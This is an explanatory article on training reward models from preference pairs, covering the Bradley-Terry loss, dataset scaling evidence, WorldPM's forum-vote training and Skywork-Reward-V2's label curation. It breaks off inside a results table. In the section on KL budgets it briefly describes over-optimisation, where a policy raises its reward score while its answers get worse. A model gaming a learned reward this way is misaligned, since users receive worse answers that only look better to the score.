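# Scaling preference data for reward models: what it has shown and which training objectives remain under-explored

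## What is a reward model, and how does it learn from preference pairs?

A reward model is a machine learning model that assigns a score or verdict to a language model's answer. Developers use it to select the best of several answers or to train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. Annotators can be people or language models.

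Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the sets of preference pairs used to train them have grown quickly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs, gathered 40 million from public sources, and trained a family of open reward models on the 26 million they kept. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, which is based on a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons and which they describe as still the dominant choice in open work. Because the objective has hardly changed as the datasets have grown, it is hard to tell how much a different objective would add at this scale.

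### Why a policy needs a learned score

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against unit tests. Developers now routinely train language models on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many requests have no answer that a program can check this way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and an early night. Neither reply contains an error, but most readers would probably prefer the warmer one. Nobody has a rule that captures why, and a crude substitute, such as counting sympathetic words, would reward excessive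 sympathy.

Developers could instead pay people to write ideal answers and train the policy to imitate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, argues that writing such answers at scale is too expensive and too demanding for the writers, whereas most people can pick the better of two answers. A policy trained on comparisons can also surpass the people who supplied them, since a person can recognise a better answer than they could write. However, each comparison label carries at most one bit of information, no matter how long the two answers are.

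### One pair, from annotator to policy

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the policy against the reward model's scores.

Suppose the two replies to the nervous presenter enter at the second step. Under the protocol of Liu and colleagues, language models first annotate the pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, which qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging replies to this prompt. A human annotator then must use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model execute any code, but makes the final judgement. The result is a triple of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. If the annotator also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply, Lambert notes that the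 most common practice is to discard that strength and keep only which reply they preferred.

The reward model starts as a pretrained language model, called its backbone. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the model reads the prompt and one reply, and training uses only the output at the reply's final token. The model scores both replies in a pair this way. The loss compares the two scores, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. Most developers make only one pass through the data, because more passes risk overfitting.

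At the third step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The policy never sees the annotator's verdict on the two replies. It sees scores on other answers to other prompts, from a model whose parameters that verdict shifted slightly. Everything therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with a closely related loss.)

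### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Scores that can take any value are easier for a neural network to produce, so write each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

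The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The score gap is thus the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by treating the quality of each answer as uncertain. It assumes that the difference between the two qualities follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The probability that A is better is then the sigmoid above. This derivation makes it clearer that the formula is an assumption about how judgements vary, which real preferences can violate.

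Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. That means multiplying the probabilities of all the labels, or more conveniently adding their logarithms. With the sign flipped, so that lower is better, each pair contributes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the training run minimises the average over the dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph mainly about image generators, points out what this amounts to: the loss pulls the predicted win probability towards the win rate in the labels. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best possible prediction is 0.70, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. If the pair has a single label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit, and only the other pairs in the dataset hold the gap in check.

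The gradient shows how hard each pair pulls. Write d for the gap r(chosen) − r(rejected). The derivative of log sigmoid(d) is 1 − sigmoid(d), so

gradient of loss = −(1 − sigmoid(d)) × (gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected))

The second bracket is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight equal to the probability that the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

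Take a reward model that gives the warm reply 1.2 and the blunt reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the warm reply is 0.69. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the weight is 0.31. Now reverse the label. The scores have not moved, but the chosen answer is now the one with the lower score, the loss is 1.17 and the weight is 0.69. Wider gaps make the contrast much starker:

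| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Labels that contradict a confident prediction get the most weight in training. When the model's scores for the two responses differ by 3, such a label gets about twenty times the weight of one that agrees with the prediction. Pairs on which the model is undecided get a weight of one half. A developer would want this weighting when the model is wrong and the label is right, but an annotator's mistake gets the same weight, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases. Label quality therefore matters more than a simple count of errors would suggest.

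### What the scores leave undetermined

Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The absolute level of the scores therefore cannot be determined from the data. A score of 1.2 has meaning only relative to another score; it is not a probability and does not mean "good". The size of a gap does have a fixed meaning under the model, where a gap of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1.

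Score gaps between answers to different prompts are harder to determine. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, gives two conditions that together make the scores unique. There must be a constraint that fixes the common offset, such as requiring all scores to sum to zero, and the comparison graph must be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Preference data for language models usually fails the second condition because annotators rarely compare answers to different prompts, so the scores for each prompt have their own arbitrary offset. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons for one prompt do inform the scores for similar prompts, because a reward model learns one function over all texts instead of a separate score for each. Still, if annotators only ever compared poems with poems and programs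 with programs, their labels would not show whether a poem scored 2.0 is better than a program scored 1.5.

### Best-of-N and the KL budget

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N sampling, requires no further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Prompt-level offsets don't affect this choice, since all N answers share a prompt. Lambert describes a variant of rejection sampling in which developers score answers to many prompts and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers overall. Offsets can distort that selection because it compares scores across prompts.

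Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and developers restrain it. They keep a frozen copy of the starting policy as a reference and maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. A KL budget limits this divergence, and the coefficient β sets the limit indirectly, with a smaller β letting the policy move further from the reference. The limit is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the policy moves too far, its reward score can keep rising while the quality of its answers falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

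Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. The policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(score / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling again cancels each prompt's arbitrary offset, but the gaps between scores still affect the policy. With β at 1, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer relative to the other by 2.2; with β at 0.1, it multiplies them by almost 3,000. Two reward models that rank every pair identically, and so behave identically under best-of-N, can therefore train quite different policies if one spreads its scores more widely.

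### Scalar and generative reward models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer and no text. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. In the common version, a developer gives a language model instructions for judging, the user's question and both answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict for the first answer, the second or a tie. This can work without any preference training, though developers also train models specifically for judging. Each verdict takes more compute than a scalar model's because the judge has to generate text, while a scalar model needs only a single pass over each answer.

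### Data, objective and training technique

Reward models differ in their data, objective and training technique, and published comparisons often change more than one of these at a time. Data choices cover the preference pairs, their labels and any curation, which means selecting, relabelling or removing pairs before training. The objective is what the model learns to predict and the loss that penalises its errors. A model that predicts a 1-to-5 rating of a single answer has a different objective from a Bradley-Terry model, even if both are trained on the same texts. Training technique covers the rest, including the backbone, batch size, number of passes over the data, regularisation and whether several models are combined in an ensemble.

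OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as Lambert recounts it, shows how these interact. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, and a ranking of 9 yields 36 pairs. The reward model overfit when these overlapping pairs were shuffled freely into the dataset, so OpenAI put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. This was mostly a change in technique, since the formula for a single pair stayed the same. But it also bears on data, because 36 pairs from one prompt are much less useful than 36 pairs from 36 prompts, and a dataset's total pair count doesn't show the difference.

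### What the benchmarks test

Liu and colleagues evaluated their models on all six benchmarks below. Each benchmark compares answers to the same prompt, so none of them can test whether scores are comparable across prompts.

- RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, contains 2,985 test cases in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The reward model is correct when it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
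- RewardBench 2 uses new prompts from people in place of prompts from older tests, and asks the reward model to find the best answer among several. Some of its items involve very similar answers or set requirements on the margin between scores.
- PPE has two parts. PPE Preference measures agreement with 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and PPE Correctness tests whether the reward model favours verifiably correct answers, with 32 candidates for each prompt.
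- RMB covers 49 categories of real-world task under the headings of helpfulness and harmlessness, with both pairwise and best-of-N tests. GPT-4 supplied the underlying ratings and people verified them.
- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content, sometimes a single altered word that introduces an error, and whether style misleads it. In its hardest setting the worse answer has the better style.
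- JudgeBench, originally a test for language models acting as judges, measures whether a reward model can identify the correct answer to difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

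## Do reward models become more accurate as preference data grows?

Reward models usually become more accurate as preference data grows if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Each doubling of the dataset then tends to add a small, fairly steady amount of accuracy. Results are much less regular on benchmarks built from other sources. Training on a tenth of a dataset has sometimes worked as well as training on all of it, and in 2024 training on a set of 80,000 pairs gave better results than training on one of 700,000.

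### How the datasets grew

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the data behind Anthropic's early assistants. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the better reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the second round, an early reward model pre-selected the replies, and crowdworkers added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. A third round, with policies retrained roughly every week, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, bringing the total to about 162,000. A typical conversation supplied four comparisons,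 so there were far fewer conversations than comparisons.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that accuracy on held-out comparisons rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Because they made only one pass through the data, they could use the accuracy partway through a run to estimate the accuracy for a smaller dataset. The trend was more regular when they trained on helpfulness or harmlessness separately, and some other data, such as comparisons of summaries, did not follow a simple curve.

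A logarithmic trend means that every doubling of the data adds the same number of points, so each further point requires more data than the last. An earlier project on summarisation found a gain of 1.1% per doubling, up to about 65,000 pairs. If that rate held from 80,000 pairs to 26 million, a little over eight doublings, it would add about nine points. Meta reported that its Llama 2 reward models were still improving at 2.9 million pairs, but nobody has shown that the rate stays constant over such a range.

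Later datasets grew mostly by replacing human annotators with language models. UltraFeedback (2023) has four answers to each prompt, rated by a language model. It remains a common baseline. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), training on UltraFeedback's original pairs raised a base model's RewardBench 2 score from 0.29 to about 0.59. In 2024, the open project RLHFlow assembled Preference 700K from eight sources. Language models wrote about 90% of its answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provided more than half of its labels.

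| Dataset | Year | Preference pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | About 162,000 | Crowdworkers |
| Llama 2 reward data | 2023 | About 2.9 million, nearly half of them internal | Mixed public sources and Meta's annotators |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 100,000, depending on how users pair the answers | Language model |
| Preference 700K | 2024 | About 700,000 | Mostly language models |
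| InternLM2-Reward | 2024 | 2.4 million, unreleased | People and language models |
| Skywork-Reward | 2024 | About 80,000 | Mostly another reward model |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 40,000 | People |
| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million | Forum votes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million after curation | People and language models |

Open preference datasets in which a person judged every pair have stayed between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of pairs. Datasets with millions of pairs come from votes, language models or closed company data, so comparing a small dataset with a large one usually also means comparing two kinds of label.

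Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, avoided that problem by training on growing portions of one dataset at a time. They used four public sets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs and backbones of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same set. The largest average gains, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, came on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the larger backbones gained least. On RewardBench, extra data from the same set usually made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. UltraFeedback scored highest on chat, Anthropic's data on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, and these strengths hardly depended on size. In one case, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's set. The backbones are old, and since larger ones gained less, a current backbone might gain even less from more of the same data.

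### Why 80,000 pairs beat 700,000

The best-known case for small datasets comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*. They began with 378,000 public pairs, filtered them down to about 80,000, and trained the same two backbones on each version and on Preference 700K. The average RewardBench scores were:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
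| Skywork's pairs before filtering, 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's pairs after filtering, about 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came before any filtering. Switching from Preference 700K to Skywork's sources added 4.9 points on the smaller backbone and 4.5 on the larger, while then discarding almost four fifths of those pairs added only 0.7 and 1.2. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the source of the pairs matters than that a small dataset is better, although it also shows that about 300,000 of the pairs were not needed.

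The gain was concentrated in the harder chat category, where the 8B model scored 67.3 when trained on Preference 700K and 84.5 when trained on the unfiltered Skywork pairs. On ordinary chat, its score fell from 98.0 to 94.6. The harder category tests whether a reward model detects flaws in answers that look good. One of Skywork's sources, OffsetBias, consists of about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error. The similarity between OffsetBias and the test probably explains much of the gain.

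Filtering then changed the balance of the mixture. About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the prompts and the answers, and these pairs could have outweighed the rest. Liu and colleagues ranked them with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding but only the top 10% elsewhere. From a safety dataset, they kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already classified correctly, because including the others hurt the model's general performance.

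Direct leakage of test prompts does not account for the win. The RewardBench team warned the Skywork team that about 5,000 of Skywork's training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, but retraining without them raised the average scores slightly, to 93.1 and 94.3. Preference 700K also contained almost three times as many overlapping prompts. Subtler tailoring to the benchmark might explain the win, and Liu and colleagues conceded that the even higher scores of their later, unreleased models could reflect overfitting.

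A higher RewardBench score also does not always mean better performance on other judgements. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that, across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on labelled tests of safety and morality, but −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes.

In the 2025 successor project, Liu and colleagues found that adding curated pairs kept raising reward models' scores well past 80,000 pairs, while adding raw public pairs helped very little.

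### WorldPM: 15 million pairs from forum votes

Forum votes are preference judgements that developers can get for free. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models first on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on human feedback, and found that the first stage reduced the amount of human feedback the models needed. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University studied how far this first stage scales.

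Each prompt was a forum question, and its two sampled replies had different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). A reply accepted by the person who asked received one extra vote. The reply with more votes became the chosen answer, however narrow the margin. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora, so the main runs used Stack Exchange alone. The term "world preference" is therefore too broad for these data, which are votes from one network of question-and-answer sites. Subject matter seemed to have little effect on the score, though, since pairs from the mathematics board alone gave 83.3.

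The main runs trained Qwen2.5 backbones of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss, batches of 10,000 and a single pass. Wang and colleagues then computed the same loss on 12 test sets. Where it fell, they describe the fall as a power law:

test loss ≈ a × (number of pairs)^(−b)

Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, for example, a doubling would cut the loss by about 3.4%. The text gives no fitted values of a or b, so it supports the claim that loss falls as data grows, but not a forecast of what 30 million pairs would achieve.

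| Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive features (3 sets) | Loss falls on all three | Loss falls on all three | Loss falls on all three |
| Objective knowledge (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Weak fall on two; rise on harder sets such as GPQA | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective preference (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The deceptive answers contain planted factual errors, or read well but are off-topic or incomplete. WorldPM reached around 90% accuracy on two of these three sets without any training on annotators' labels. This is good evidence that increasing the volume of preference data can, by itself, train a reward model to detect flaws in well-written answers.

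The objective tests cover coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Wang and colleagues call the pattern on these tests emergent because more data helped consistently only at 72B. They tested no model between 7B and 72B, so the experiment cannot show whether the ability appears suddenly or builds up gradually. They also describe a "moment of epiphany" at about 12.6 million pairs, when the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly and its gradients spiked. They interpret this as the model discovering a more general representation of preference, but a single run cannot rule out a quirk of the optimiser or the data order.

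Forum training also helped as a first stage before fine-tuning, especially when annotated data was scarce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B models with and without it on datasets of three sizes. With about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated set, forum training raised accuracy on RM-Bench's coding tests from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, it raised coding accuracy by only 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics tests by 1.6 points.

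### Why did the subjective tests stay flat?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena labelled one of the three subjective test sets, trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 supplied the helpfulness labels in RMB. The loss on all three levelled off early or rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that criteria conflict, most clearly over style. Longer replies tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and their models learned that pattern first. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on validation pairs where the longer reply had won, and it barely changed afterward. On pairs where the shorter reply had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the data. More training therefore weakens the preference for length. If a test set's annotators like long answers, a model losing this bias can improve in other respects without scoring higher.

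To check this, they predicted each test label from the reward model's score gap together with differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. On the Arena and GPT-4 labels, controlling for style made more difference as data and model size grew, as their explanation predicts. It also revealed a hidden benefit of model size, with the 72B model now ahead of the 7B except on the GPT-4 labels. But style explains only part of the pattern, because the results still did not improve with more training data, which they acknowledge as an open question. On HelpSteer2, where the curve was also flat, controlling for style changed almost nothing, so style explains very little there.

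Overconfidence is a less obvious possible explanation for the lack of improvement. The Bradley-Terry loss penalises confident errors heavily, so if a model's score gaps widen while its rankings stay the same, its loss on disputed pairs goes up. The style analysis also controls for this, because it refits the weight on the score gap and so removes any general inflation of the scores. There was still no improvement after this adjustment.

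Random errors in the test labels would blur progress without hiding it completely. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a real gain of four points in accuracy is measured as two. A 7B model trained on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs agreed with the Arena labels 63.1% of the time. Label noise had not capped its score, because models trained on the RLHFlow pairs without the WorldPM stage agreed more often, 65.5% of the time at 7B and 67.6% at 72B.

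Errors in the training labels also look like a weak explanation. Suppose annotators prefer answer A 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. A still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, so a model fitted to them should rank A first, only with less confidence. Shen and colleagues saw this when they deliberately flipped labels. Predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and at 30% flipped most models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which is too strong, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy and the worst case, a 7B model on Anthropic's data, kept only 79% of its peak. If that peak was 65%, the model's accuracy fell to about 51%, close to guessing.

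Wang and colleagues tested the forum labels more directly by discarding pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This improved the Quora data a great deal but the Stack Exchange data only slightly. With 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, filtering with one reward model left agreement with the Arena labels unchanged at 63.1%, and filtering with another raised it to 63.7%.

They also trained models on the discarded pairs alone, and those models' preferences were almost exactly reversed. They take this as a sign that the discarded votes were genuine preferences and not noise, but that inference does not hold. Every discarded pair was selected because its label contradicted the filtering model's judgement, so a model trained on these pairs would learn the reversed judgement even if the votes had been random.

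That leaves disagreement among raters. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. When two groups' preferences differ systematically, more pairs from one group improve the estimate of what that group likes but may not bring it closer to what the other likes. WorldPM's results fit this account well. Accuracy on held-out forum votes, which are also subjective preferences, kept rising with data and model size. After fine-tuning on just 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, a 72B model agreed with 65.5% of the Arena labels if it had trained on forum votes first, and 62.2% if it had not. The model had learned something relevant to Arena voters from the forum data, and this became visible after a little training on labels from a different group.

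The third finding is therefore best read as a limit on transfer between communities, where 15 million votes from one do not steadily improve predictions of another's taste. WorldPM does not test whether 15 million votes from Chatbot Arena would improve predictions of other Chatbot Arena votes. The logarithmic gains that Bai and colleagues saw on their own crowdworkers' preferences suggest that they would.

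### More prompts, more answers or more labels

Ten thousand labels could cover 10,000 prompts with one pair each, 1,000 prompts with ten pairs each, or 2,500 pairs with four labels each.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence, and it found that adding prompts improved reward models more than adding answers per prompt, though both helped. The study varied the two separately when training reward models on chat, mathematics and code, and judged each model by the quality of the answers it picked in best-of-N sampling. The larger gain from prompts is plausible because further answers to one question mostly repeat the same considerations, while a new question can bring in new ones.

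Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on comparisons labelled by a 70B reward model in place of humans. They increased the number of prompts to as many as 1,000, with 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the 70B model's score for the answers that the smaller models selected. The gain in this score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with an R² of 97% to 99%. On that curve, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. The curve has this shape because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and, if answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of log m.

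*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) seems to point the other way, reporting that, for the same number of annotations, ranking more answers per prompt beat adding prompts. But the study trained policies directly on the ranked answers, without a reward model. A longer ranking is more likely to contain an excellent answer for the policy to imitate, an advantage that does not carry over to a reward model, which learns to tell answers apart. For test sets, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that, at a fixed annotation budget, more answers per prompt improved predictions of best-of-N results, though the benefits faded quickly, and did not significantly improve predictions of reinforcement learning results.

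Which answers annotators compare can affect the reward model even when the amount of data stays fixed. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ran simulations with a gold reward model as the annotator. Comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual same-prompt pairs, and the advantage was largest when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Human annotators might find it hard to judge whether a poem is better than a program, a difficulty the simulations don't include. Shen and colleagues, who kept same-prompt pairs and selected those with the least similar answers, saw a benefit for their 350-million-parameter model but hardly any for larger ones.

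None of these experiments varies the number of labels per pair on its own. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. But the same money would buy single labels on three times as many pairs, and the Bradley-Terry loss already averages over errors on similar pairs. Bai and colleagues chose quantity, hoping that diverse data with little filtering would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, carefully validated set, but they did not compare the two.

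MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 pairs, would allow a direct test at small scale, because two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair. *ResponseRank* used this dataset but drew one of the four labels at random for each pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and dropped ties, which made up 26% of the annotations. Training one model on a single label per pair and another on all four would isolate the effect of the extra labels. Giving the single-label model four times as many pairs would then show whether annotators' time is better spent labelling new pairs or relabelling the same ones.

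## What did curating 26 million pairs show?

Liu and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry reward model can keep improving on millions of public preference pairs if the labels are checked first. Their 8B model averages 85.8 across seven benchmark scores, 12 points more than the best earlier open model, which has 70B parameters. Most of the improvement they could trace came from better labels, especially those guided by human judgement. It is less clear how much the number of curated pairs mattered. Every run used the same loss, so the project did not test whether another would have done better.

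The pool, called SynPref-40M, combined more than 40 public datasets. Over 99% of its pairs contain prompts or answers that language models wrote, and more than 70% involve requests for information or coding help. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new answers to the collected prompts but could not afford this at scale, so they kept the existing answers and worked on the labels. Pairs that people had originally labelled went into Stage 1 of the pipeline, and the rest went into Stage 2.

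### Stage 1: eight rounds of labelling

Stage 1 started with the 80,000 pairs from the earlier Skywork-Reward project and grew to about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators labelled some of the pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and language models labelled the rest. The annotators prioritized pairs tagged as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded a pair if they could not tell which answer was better.

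Each round began by training a Bradley-Terry model on the pairs that language models had labelled and testing it on the pairs that people had labelled. For each human-labelled pair, the reward model's scores imply a probability p that the annotator's choice is the better answer. A retrieval program then searched the unverified pool for similar pairs, comparing numerical summaries of the conversation and its annotated attributes. The number it could retrieve, k, depended on p:

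k = 8, if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A pair the reward model got wrong therefore brought in up to eight similar pairs. A pair it got right brought in up to four at p = 0.6, and only one at p = 0.95. This concentrated the new labels on the kinds of questions where the model was weak.

Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar pairs with human labels, so that they could follow the annotators' standards. Each language model answered several times, a vote settled its verdict, and the pipeline then combined the verdicts of different models. To test this method, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original human labels:

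| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators had used language models and search engines, which favours methods similar to theirs. Even so, the retrieved examples brought a clear improvement.

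Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That rate implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels in total, although Liu and colleagues say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

### Stage 2: filtering by agreement

Stage 2 processed the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human labelling. It used two Bradley-Terry reward models. The Stage 1 model was the best one from Stage 1, and the human-verified model was trained only on pairs that people had verified.

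A pair stayed in the dataset with its original label if the human-verified model agreed with the label and either the Stage 1 model or the language models agreed too. A reward model counted as agreeing if it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, by any margin. The language models judged only pairs where the Stage 1 model disagreed with the label, to save money. About 5 million pairs passed without any new annotation.

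The two stages together kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also recovered discarded pairs by swapping their chosen and rejected answers.

### How the finished models scored

The table compares the 8B Llama model with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model. The last column gives the results when the language models that labelled the data voted as a panel on the benchmark questions.

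| Benchmark | Earlier best, 70B | 8B, 26 million pairs | 8B, flipped pairs added | Language-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
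| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The model improved least on RewardBench, where earlier models had left little room for improvement, and most on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's hardest setting, where the worse answer has the better style, accuracy rose from 54.0 to 86.5. The 70B model still scored higher, 86.2 to 81.2, on the part of RewardBench 2 that has questions with several equally good answers.

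The earlier Skywork model is a closer comparison than the 70B model because it has the same Llama-3.1-8B backbone and was trained on the 80,000 seed pairs. It averages 69.1, so the new data and labels added almost 17 points. The backbone also matters, since Qwen3-8B averaged only 79.3 after training on the same 26 million pairs.

The 8B model's average is almost identical to the panel's, which suggests that much of what it learned was the panel's judgement, which it can now apply with far less compute. The panel still scores higher on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where answers are right or wrong and a judge benefits from working through the problem, while the 8B model scores higher on the other five benchmarks. On an internal set of human judgements, the 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

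### Raw pairs against curated pairs

To separate the effect of curation from that of volume, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on all the pairs gathered up to each round, with and without curation. They used an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset and averaged the scores from every benchmark except RewardBench 2. They later added a baseline in which the current best reward model and language models filtered the same pairs without human-labelled examples as a guide.

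| Pairs gathered up to | Original labels | Curated | Curated, plus flipped rejects | Filtered without human guidance | Same, plus flipped rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

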